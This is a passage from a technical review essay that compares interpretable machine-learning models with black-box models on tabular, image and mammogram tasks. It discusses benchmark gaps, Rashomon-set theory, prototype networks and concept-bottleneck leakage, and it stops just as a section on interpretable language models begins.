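| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
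| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 38.7% | 32.1% |

The EBM comes 58th and the linear model 94th. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 rating points, so it should have the lower error on about 98% of datasets. The EBM entry blends several EBMs, which makes it harder to interpret, but blending has little effect on its results. Without it, the tuned EBM has a rating of 1,220 and a gap of 21.2%.

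The older argument for readable models still partly holds. The EBM's gap is only 3.5 points larger overall than that of LightGBM, the kind of black box that companies have used for years. The difference is 2.7 points in classification and nearly 6 in regression. The GAMs in the earlier benchmarks looked competitive because they were compared with boosted trees and older neural networks, and these results suggest they were nearly competitive with those models.

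Foundation models now lead LightGBM by as much as LightGBM leads a linear model, and by slightly more when measured by Elo. The EBM's average error is about 16 points higher than that of the leading models, which is evidence against the claim that interpretable models match the best black boxes on tabular data in 2026.

Some of that gap comes from how the maintainers calculate it. The "best entry" on each dataset is whichever of 99 won, partly by luck, so even the leaders have a gap of 3% or 4%. The datasets also favour methods that do well when the data don't change between training and testing, because Erickson and colleagues kept only datasets for which a random split makes sense. Cheng and colleagues report results on a second suite, BeyondArena, whose 142 datasets include splits by time and by group. The gap between the top foundation model and LightGBM is smaller there, at 9.6 points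 instead of 12.7. BeyondArena's table has no row for the EBM, so we can't tell from it whether additive models catch up as CoGA²M did.

### Single trees

TabArena includes methods that combine many decision trees, but no single tree. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) gives a small comparison on seven datasets, scoring models by macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

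| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above a threshold | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
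| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression scores 0.015 below XGBoost on German credit but 0.414 below it on gestures, where the decision tree scores 0.190 below XGBoost. Trees do much better than linear models when the outcome depends on combinations of features, as with car ratings. But a tree that scores 0.844 on forest cover, which has over half a million rows, may have too many branches for anyone to follow.

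XNNTab is the researchers' own model, and they call it fully interpretable. It is a neural network, and a second network separates its internal signals into simpler features. A program then looks for a short rule to describe each feature, such as "not married, under 37 and with less than a set amount of schooling". The prediction is a weighted sum of the features. On most of these datasets, its performance is close to XGBoost's.

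The label is too generous. The program finds the rules after training, and on the income data the printed rules cover between 24% and 82% of the people who strongly activate the corresponding feature. The network computes with the features, not the rules, so the rules are post-hoc explanations of the kind Rudin objects to. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and sometimes incomplete. Each prediction also uses an average of 19 active features for German credit and 115 for forest cover.

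### Readable versions of foundation models

Other researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making its last step readable. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit a separate linear model for each prediction. Their method, TICL³, first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions across the whole table. For a new applicant, it uses the foundation model's internal representations to find the most similar known applicants, then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs.

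Each feature's contribution to the score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the coefficient for debt as a share of income is 0.012 per percentage point, an applicant 10 points above average gets 0.12 added to the score for default. As in an EBM, these contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score.

Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 evaluations on classification benchmarks. TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, the foundation model it uses, and beat CatBoost in 266 of the evaluations. The gap to TabICLv2 is small, but TICL³ is less interpretable than an EBM. It gives every applicant a different linear model, so a regulator could not check one set of curves for everybody. Eisenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the contributions don't explain why the foundation model chose those neighbours.

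Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, use known cases instead of coefficients. Their method, KernelICL, replaces the last layer of the foundation model TabICL with a weighted average,

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Each y is the outcome of a known case (1 for default, 0 for repayment), and the weights add up to 1. Cases that the network places close to the new one get larger weights. A loan officer could say that an applicant's risk is 60% because three of the five most similar past borrowers defaulted.

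On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, KernelICL was right 82.88% of the time, against 83.33% for the standard version of TabICL, which averages 32 runs. But KernelICL's most accurate versions spread the weight of each prediction over the equivalent of 12% to 29% of the known cases. In a table of 10,000 borrowers, that is at least 1,200 people, too many for a loan officer to review. When Miftachov and colleagues limited KernelICL to five neighbours, its accuracy fell to 81.28%.

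The version that a person could check is about two points less accurate than the original, but still much better than finding the five nearest cases with the raw features. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL with five neighbours was right for 75.3% of 154 test patients, against 68.8% for the raw-feature method. Its neighbours resembled the patient most closely on blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors.

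KernelICL also matches the original TabICL, which is no longer among the best models. On TabArena's classification datasets, the original TabICL is rated 1,405, closer to the EBM's 1,302 than to LimiX-2's 1,929. TICL³ starts from a stronger model, rated 1,571. Neither study shows that the leading models of October 2026 would lose as little performance with a readable last step.

Miftachov and colleagues mention a third design, GAMformer, in which a foundation model produces the curves of a GAM in a single pass. Users can read its one set of curves in full, but its predictions are still sums of those curves, so it has the same limits as any GAM.

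### Where the gap would change a decision

A more accurate black box is worth using only if it would change enough decisions to justify relying on a model that nobody can check. The evidence shows no accuracy gap that large for re-arrest, loan default or the life outcomes in the Fragile Families data. A court or a bank that used a black box for these predictions would get at most one or two more right in a hundred, and might get none.

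The gap is large where the columns are raw measurements and the model has to recognise a pattern in them. A logistic regression on the gesture data would be useless, and even the decision tree misses much of what XGBoost finds. Few people need to dispute an individual output in these tasks, so the loss of readability also matters less.

Predicting quantities is the harder case, because the EBM's accuracy gap is wide enough to matter and people want reasons for the predictions. If an EBM's typical error on house prices were 50,000, the best method's would be about 42,000, based on the average gap on TabArena's regression datasets. If a linear model had the same error, the best method's would be about 31,000. A tax office that values a million homes would notice the EBM's larger error, but owners who appeal would want to see its curves. These averages come from only 13 datasets, so the office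 would need to measure the gap on its own sales.

The 2019 review doesn't settle the question for ordinary clinical prediction, because it predates tabular foundation models. Erickson and colleagues found that these models do best on small datasets, and the median study in the review had 1,250 patients. On TabArena's classification datasets, the leading models would raise an EBM's AUC of 0.90 to roughly 0.92. When predicting death, they would correctly rank about 20 more of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who dies and one who survives. Whether that saves lives depends on how many patients are close to the threshold at which doctors would treat them differently, and we can't tell that for a particular ward from an average over 38 unrelated datasets.

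## Why can a simple model do as well, and when can it not?

Interpretable models perform nearly as well as black boxes on the arrest and loan data, but much worse on the hand-gesture data. The similar results come partly from the limits of testing and partly from randomness in the outcomes. Simple models do much worse when they cannot express the pattern compactly.

### What a test can tell apart

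If a model is right on 70% of 1,000 test cases, its standard error, the typical distance between a score on a sample this size and the model's true accuracy, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. A second model that scores 71% could easily be less accurate. Showing that a one-point lead is real would take about 17,000 cases per model if each had its own test set. If both models were tested on the same cases and disagreed on one in ten, about 4,000 would be enough, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference.

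Two models can tie on a small test even when one is better. A test on 1,000 cases would usually miss a difference of one percentage point in accuracy, but a lender with a million applicants would make 10,000 more mistakes with the worse model.

Training has the same problem, because the algorithm also chooses among models using a limited sample. *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising sets of good models, cites theoretical work showing that when data are finite, there will inevitably be several models that are indistinguishably good.

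### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it formally. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the training error of model f. If f* is the best model in the class and θ is a tolerance, then

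Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F.

Suppose a class has 1,000 models, the best one is wrong on 30% of the training cases, and θ is one percentage point. If 40 of the models are wrong on at most 31% of the cases, the set has 40 members and the ratio is 4%. For models with continuous weights, the ratio is calculated from volumes instead of counts.

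Programs can now list the whole set for sparse decision trees, but according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), listing it is intractable in general.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that if a complex class has a large Rashomon set, the set probably contains a simple model. They prove versions of this under two sets of assumptions.

One version of the argument assumes that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1,000 of 100,000 complex models are good, and 526 of the 100,000 are picked at random to be the simple class, the chance that it includes at least one good model is about 99.5%. The proof is sound, but nobody chooses simple models at random, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the example artificial.

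The other version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model with nearly the same outputs, and that small changes in the outputs cause only small changes in the loss. A simple model near the middle of a large region of good models must then be good too. If the Rashomon set has room for ten separate such regions, it contains at least ten good simple models.

How closely a simple model can match the true pattern depends on the problem. A function with ten steps can stay within 0.05 of a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If several features interact, the steps become a grid of boxes, and the guaranteed error for a fixed grid shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of boxes and d the number of features. Halving that error takes twice as many boxes with one feature and about a thousand times as many with ten.

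Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested the idea on 38 public tables. They fitted five kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five points. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods scored within about five points of each other and did about as well on new data as in training. But the methods also scored similarly on some tables with small ratios.

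The share called "large" here was about 10⁻³⁷ per cent. Much of the reason it is so small is how the trees are counted. A tree seven questions deep has 128 endpoints, and each can predict yes or no, so every arrangement of questions comes in 2¹²⁸ versions (about 3 × 10³⁸), nearly all of them useless. With a share this small, the lottery theorem guarantees nothing for these tables, because a simple class would need more than 10³⁹ members before one was likely to be good.

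The argument for real data therefore depends on simple models being close to complex ones, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr conjecture that real problems meet such conditions. Their five-point tolerance is also wider than most of the gaps people argue about on tabular data.

The work does yield a quick rule of thumb, which Rudin and colleagues repeat. If several different standard algorithms perform about equally well, the slower search for a simple model is worth doing.

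### How noise enlarges the set

Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes because one of them loses a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such randomness, or noise, explains why so many tabular datasets have large Rashomon sets.

A short calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose each outcome flips at random with probability ρ. A model with error e on the original outcomes now has an expected error of

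ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

With ρ = 0.25, an error rate of 10% rises to 30%, and one of 14% rises to 32%. The gap between the two models shrinks from four percentage points to two, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best.

Noise also makes the loss vary more from case to case. If a model is wrong on a share e of cases, the variance of its loss is e(1 − e). For the first model, noise raises this variance from 0.09 to 0.21. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove that the variance rises under random label flips and under several more realistic kinds of noise. This is the first step in their explanation of how noise leads to simple models.

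In the second step, higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to true error. For all the truly good models at once, their bound on the gap between the two is

(2/3n) × ln(M/δ) + √(2σ² × ln(M/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of training cases, M the number of truly good models, σ² the largest variance among them, and δ the chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 cases, a million good models and δ = 5%, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.21 raises the bound from 6.6 to 9.5 points. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the gap itself grows, but the gap did grow when the researchers added noise to four real datasets.

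In the third step, an analyst who sees a model do much worse on new data than in training decides to switch to a simpler class of models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues simulated this with cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held out from training. The selected trees became shallower as the noise increased.

The fourth step is that good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. The proof covers decision trees and assumes that every endpoint of every good tree is right by a clear margin and that some features are too weak to produce a good model by themselves. In measurements on 19 datasets, the share of good models also fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more features.

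*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) then uses the earlier argument about closeness to infer from a large ratio that an even simpler model can perform well. This inference still depends on the unproved assumption that simple models come close enough to complex ones.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove directly that noise increases the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, but this noise is in the features, not the outcomes. For trees they relied on an experiment in which they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted all the good trees of depth four. On average, the count rose with the noise. They acknowledge that the evidence for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from tight theorems.

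Noise also acts like a stronger penalty on complexity, as Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, show. With random flips, for example, GOSDT, which charges a penalty λ for each leaf, in effect minimises

e + λ/(1 − 2ρ) × number of leaves

on the original outcomes. At ρ = 0.25 the penalty doubles, so an extra leaf has to correct twice as many of the original outcomes to be worth adding.

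Boner and colleagues also list eight datasets on reoffending and credit for which trees with only four to ten leaves match black-box accuracy, including COMPAS with five leaves and German credit with four. In the macro F1 comparison of single trees, however, a decision tree scored 0.071 lower than XGBoost on German credit, so such a match can depend on how people build and score the tree.

Rudin's statements of the conclusion are stronger than the theorems. She says in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), that simple models will perform as well as complex ones "under very general conditions" when the data are noisy. She writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) that huge neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't".

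Foundation models' lead on TabArena makes that doubtful for at least some tables. This may be because the noise argument concerns how much complexity a single table can support, whereas a foundation model has also learned from millions of artificial tables what relationships to expect.

### Many good models, but no simple one

Even a dataset with little noise can have many good models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes neural networks retrained with different random starting weights and data orderings. On handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), all the networks performed within a small tolerance of the best. But they were all neural networks, so their number is not evidence that a model from some readable class can perform nearly as well.

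Parity is a simple function that small decision trees cannot approximate. The input is n bits, each 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if the number of ones is odd. The machine that breaks down when exactly one of its two valves is open follows parity on two bits, and its tree has four leaves.

A decision tree that computes the parity of n bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) must check every bit on every branch, because changing a bit it skipped would change the right answer but not the prediction. The tree therefore needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is over a million for 20 bits. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree that checks only 19 of the 20 bits on each branch is right half the time.

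Additive models do no better, because with three or more bits, no single bit or pair of bits is related to the answer. A GAM with pairwise terms would have flat curves and give every row a probability of 50%.

Yet a one-line program can compute parity by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after dividing by two. A tree could also do it with a single split if the split could test whether the total is odd. Whether a function is readable therefore depends on the language the model is written in, and a proof that no small tree exists doesn't rule out a short program.

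Depth gives neural networks a similar advantage. Two ReLU nodes can compute the function 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying it twice in a row gives two peaks, and applying it ten times gives 512.

A ten-layer network can do this with 20 nodes, two per layer. A network with only one layer needs 1,023 nodes to match it, because each node adds at most one bend to the graph. A decision tree needs 1,025 leaves to predict whether the result is above ½. But a person can again describe the function briefly, as one step repeated ten times.

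### When small trees can approximate a complex model

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines when a small decision tree can imitate a complex yes-or-no model, such as a neural network. The tree may use only a fixed set of tests and must work for every possible distribution of the inputs. The paper proves that there are exactly three cases and illustrates them with a model that outputs "yes" for points inside a disc.

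If the tree can split only on a point's horizontal position, it cannot classify every point correctly. It gives the same answer for any two points on the same vertical line, even when one is inside the disc and the other is outside.

A decision tree that can split the data along any straight line can approximate a disc as accurately as anyone likes by enclosing it in a polygon. But no fixed depth is enough for every distribution of points, because the polygon needs more sides as the points crowd closer to the disc's edge.

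In the third case, no points fall in a thin ring around the disc, so a polygon whose edges lie within the ring classifies every point correctly. Eight straight lines are enough if the ring's width is 10% of the disc's radius, and 23 are enough if it is 1%.

Bressan and colleagues also prove that there is no case between the last two when the allowed questions have a finite VC dimension, which limits how flexibly they can sort points. If the required accuracy limits the depth at all, then some constant depth works for every accuracy and every distribution.

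They call such a function interpretable, but the constant can be enormous. For example, parity on 20 bits qualifies because a tree of depth 20, with about a million leaves, computes it exactly. The theory also doesn't cover how hard the tree is to find.

Matching a network's accuracy can be easier than reproducing its individual predictions. When outcomes are noisy, a small decision tree may make different mistakes than the network and still be right just as often.

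### Language, facts and size

Rudin says neural networks succeed on images and language because these problems are not noisy. She calls a problem noisy if the right answer is still random once the input is known. Images mostly fit her explanation, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

This explanation fits language less well. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, which is a noisy problem by Rudin's own definition, because the next word after "she left her keys on the" could be "table", "shelf" or "counter".

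The amount of data is probably a more important difference from loans. On a billion test words, a model that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 0.0014 points, if we treat the words as independent cases. With a billion training cases, the bound of 9.5 points in the noise argument falls below 0.01 points. The noise is still there, but it is no longer a reason to choose a simpler model.

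A model that answers questions about the world also has to store facts, which puts a provable lower limit on its size. A million unrelated yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of a million people has a driving licence, have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations of answers. There are too few descriptions shorter than a million bits to cover them all, so a model that gives all the answers correctly generally needs about a million bits. Changing the language the model is written in does not generally remove this limit, whereas parity can be written as a one-line program.

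But size is different from opacity:

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A loan score with three lines | A collision-avoidance network with 300 nodes |
| **Large** | A telephone directory with ten million entries | A language model with billions of weights |

Nobody can take in a whole phone directory, but anyone can look up a number in it, and the publisher can correct one entry without affecting the others. The directory passes Lipton's test of simulatability for a single prediction, though not for the whole model. A language model spreads facts over weights that it also uses for other things, so there is no entry to look up. The need to store many facts explains why language models are large, but not why they are opaque.

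A developer could move the facts into a readable database and leave a smaller model to handle the language. That remaining part might be small or readable, but no theorem settles the question. Grammar has some short rules, but speakers also know thousands of habits that follow from no rule, such as saying "strong tea" but "powerful engine". Those could go into a readable list too, if someone could identify them all.

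## How close do interpretable models come on images?

Interpretable models for tables rely on columns that each mean something, but Rudin and colleagues note that a single pixel is not useful on its own. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, contains 150,528 brightness values. An additive model could fit a curve to each one, but the brightness of one fixed pixel is almost useless for telling whether the picture shows a sparrow, because aiming the camera slightly further left would put a different part of the bird at that pixel.

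An accurate image model needs features that combine many pixels, such as one that responds to a striped wing anywhere in the picture. Researchers let a deep network learn these features and try to keep the rest of the calculation readable.

### Adding up patches

The simplest design adds up evidence from small pieces of the picture. Brendel and Bethge's *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) describes such models, called BagNets, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A BagNet scores each patch of 33 by 33 pixels for every category, averages the scores over all patches, and picks the category with the highest average. Anyone can see how much each patch contributed, because nothing outside a patch affects its score. However, the patch scores still come from an ordinary deep network.

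BagNets had the right category among their top five guesses for 87.6% of photographs, against 90.1% for VGG-16, a well-known deep network. With 17-pixel patches the figure fell to 80.5%. Similar methods from before deep learning reached at most 75%. Newer networks were already more accurate than VGG-16, so the gap between BagNets and the best black boxes was wider.

The patch scores also showed what the model had learned. It recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture included green cucumber. But a BagNet can't use how parts are arranged, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a real bicycle would.

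### Comparing parts with examples

Chen, Li and colleagues in Rudin's group built ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). They tested it on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

An ordinary deep network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per species, each of which is the list of numbers for a patch of a training photograph. For each prototype, it finds the cell at the smallest distance d and calculates a similarity of

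log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. A species' total is a weighted sum of the similarities. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing. A person can check this sum and look at the stored patches, but not follow how the network produced the numbers it compares.

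Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six different networks. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below that of the same network without prototypes (78.0% against 81.5%) to 2.9 points above it (78.0% against 75.1%). Three ProtoPNets added together reached 84.8%, close to the best black boxes of the time, but the combination uses 30 prototypes per species.

Two studies from 2026 report newer versions. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, leave a trained network unchanged and replace only its last step, so that it matches each patch to entries in a fixed "codebook" of typical patches. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, give each species five channels that compete for every location in the picture, so that each channel's evidence comes from a single place. Both studies tested the same two networks on the birds:

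| Network | Black box in OPAL study | OPAL | Black box in ProtoQuant study | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% |

Carretero and colleagues conclude that OPAL outperforms its black-box counterparts. But their black boxes score 4 to 12 points lower than the same networks in the ProtoQuant study, and OPAL scores lower than the ProtoQuant versions. Their larger ConvNeXt networks also did worse than the smallest one, which suggests that their training recipe did not suit the black boxes. Rudin complains about weak baselines, and here they favour the interpretable model.

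ProtoQuant's results are more convincing because it is compared with stronger black boxes. On ImageNet, its first guess was correct for 77.9% of photographs with ResNet-50, against 80.9% for the black box. The gap was smaller with ConvNeXt-Large (82.9% against 84.1%) and with a vision transformer, a network that relates image patches to each other (80.1% against 80.7%).

However, these versions of ProtoQuant can use thousands of codebook entries. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten per species on the bird data, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and further training raised it to 86.1%. The version a person could read is therefore about two points behind the black box.

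Results since 2021 suggest that interpretable image networks are usually one to three points less accurate than a good baseline. Rudin and colleagues had made a stronger claim that year, that these networks do not sacrifice accuracy even on the hardest benchmarks.

### Do prototypes match what people see?

A prototype explains a prediction only if the patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person. Brendel and Bethge objected early on that two patches can have similar lists of numbers without sharing anything a person would recognise. In a network such as ResNet-50, each cell of the grid can also draw on most of the picture, so ProtoPNet may highlight a wing while relying partly on the head or the background.

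Researchers have since measured the mismatch using purity, a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a prototype picks out the same part of the bird. ProtoPNet scores 0.44, and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, scores 0.13. PIP-Net, a later model, scores 0.92 with a finer grid than the others, but only 0.35 when Janusz and colleagues gave it the usual 7 × 7 grid.

Prototypes can also be redundant. *Diverse by Design* (2026) shows an example in which five of ProtoPNet's prototypes matched the background. The model can be unstable too. In one test, small changes to the photographs reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2% and activated different prototypes.

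Each of these problems has a fix. *Diverse by Design* pushes prototypes apart and steers them towards the bird, reaching 81.7% accuracy. ProtoQuant's fixed codebook limits the loss from small changes to 1.7 points. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes two parts, such as a head and a wing. Splitting ten of them raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

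*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of what each prototype stands for. This may help users, but it is a post-hoc explanation of a model that was meant not to need one.

The number of prototypes behind each prediction is another obstacle. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) retrained several of these models without tuning them for the best results. ProtoPNet was 70.2% accurate on the birds and used an average of 1,348 of its 2,000 prototypes per prediction. PIP-Net reached 74.0% with 68 prototypes per prediction, which is still a lot to inspect.

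### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model avoids the question of what a prototype means by naming its features in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a deep network g to predict concepts from a picture x, and a small model f to predict the answer from the concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). The bird model used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and its f was a logistic regression. The knee X-ray model used ten, such as bone spurs and narrowing between the bones, and its f was a small neural network. The network g remains a black box, but a radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can change that value and see the new prediction.

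On the X-rays, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades compared with 0.441. On the birds, the standard network was 82.5% accurate. The bottleneck reached 80.1% when Koh and colleagues trained both parts together, and 76.0% when they trained them separately. Correcting some of the wrong concepts by hand made the bottleneck clearly more accurate than the standard network.

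The higher accuracy of joint training may come from leakage, in which the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. Suppose two species both have red wings. The network could output 0.91 for "red wing" on one and 0.97 on the other. Both scores mean "yes" to a reader, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how much of the accuracy on birds the concepts can explain. They trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time. A bottleneck trained in the usual way reached 72.6%, and CEM, a variant that passes on a longer list of numbers for each concept, reached 76.9%. The annotations contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the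 size of the gap suggests that some of the bottlenecks' accuracy comes from information other than the concepts.

The labels are part of the reason. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, to remove mistakes. These labels disagree with the annotations of individual photographs in about 18% of cases, often because the part isn't visible. A network that recognises the species can therefore match every concept label without detecting any of the concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a user study, had to leave out photographs in which participants could not see the labelled parts.

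Saralajew and colleagues then limited what the network could see. Its concept scores alone identified the species 72% of the time when it saw the whole bird. This fell to 43% with BagNet's 33-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the part that a concept describes, although changing the network may have had other effects.

Even the patch-based model often relied on the wrong part of the image. When all birds of a species shared the same concept labels, it predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail mostly from the head, because the head identifies the species well. In another test, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered CEM's score for that concept by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species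 in 19.4% of cases. A person who corrects "curved beak" in such a model may be changing a number that the model uses for something else.

An early fix was to round the scores to yes or no, but 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species if they are the same for every bird of that species. Training on the annotations of individual photographs makes the model use the right part of the image more often. The strictest version also uses small patches and learns the concepts without species labels, and it reaches only 25% accuracy.

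Alternatively, researchers could accept some leakage. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument that leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, and they ask only that researchers identify its source before attributing the model's accuracy to the concepts. A longer and better-labelled list might also close much of the gap. Labelling is less of a problem for the knee X-rays because radiologists graded each image separately.

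### A purpose for each layer

Instead of adding a readable last step, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derive the whole network from a stated goal. Their network, CRATE, cuts a picture into patches, represents each as a list of numbers, and changes the lists layer by layer to increase

R − Rᶜ − λ × number of non-zero entries.

R is roughly the number of bits needed to store all the lists together at a fixed precision, and Rᶜ is the number needed if similar patches are stored in groups. For example, at a precision of 1, the formula gives 0.79 bits for the lists (1, 0) and (1, 0), and 1 bit for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Increasing the whole expression makes patches within a group more alike, keeps the groups apart and sets most entries to zero.

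Each layer takes one step towards this goal. The first half of the layer lowers Rᶜ, and Yu and colleagues show that this calculation closely resembles attention, the operation ordinary transformers use to relate patches to each other. The second half produces the zeros. Yu and colleagues call the result "fully mathematically interpretable".

CRATE is interpretable in a narrower sense than a points score. A mathematician can say what each operation is for, but the network still learns its groups from data, and these may not match anything people have a name for. A birdwatcher therefore can't learn from CRATE why it labelled a photo "sparrow". An earlier network, ReduNet, went further and calculated its weights directly, without the usual training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that this took a lot of computation and might have needed thousands of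 layers.

The first CRATE models were not meant to compete with the most accurate transformers, according to *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). After pretraining on a bigger set of photographs, an enlarged version in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and a still larger one reached 85.1%.

These scores are in the same range as those of the black boxes in the ProtoQuant study, but the comparison is loose because the enlarged CRATE models cut pictures into 8-pixel squares. That gives four times as many patches as the usual 16-pixel squares, and sixteen times as many pairs of patches to relate. The similar scores therefore don't show that CRATE would match the black boxes with the same compute.

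### Mammograms

Breast screening is a harder test of these designs than identifying birds, because a radiologist has to decide whether to order a biopsy. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet into a model called IAIA-BL. It compares the edge of a lump with stored examples, such as smooth or spiky edges, and estimates from the similarities whether the lump is cancerous. Because they had only about 1,100 images, radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of them so that the stored examples would not come from healthy tissue. IAIA-BL classified the edges as accurately as a black-box model trained on the same data.

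A larger study shows a clearer loss of accuracy. Mirai is a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) suspected that it relied mainly on differences between the left and right breast. They kept Mirai's early layers and replaced the rest with a comparison of the two sides that shows radiologists where the tissue differs most. They tested this model, AsymMirai, on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients.

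| Prediction | AsymMirai (AUC) | Mirai (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai's AUC is 0.05 lower than Mirai's for both periods, more than twice the gap between an EBM and the best black boxes on TabArena's classification tables. In 183 patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted the same tissue year after year, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92. This suggests that a radiologist could judge when to trust the score by checking whether the highlighted area stays the same, but the group is small, and the result would need confirming in other hospitals.

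## Can a language model be built to be interpretable?

Words, unlike single pixels, mean something to people, so people can build a language model that anyone can read from start to finish. Such models count word sequences and predict text far worse than neural networks do. Three newer designs restrict a neural network so that people can read part of its calculation.

### Counting word sequences

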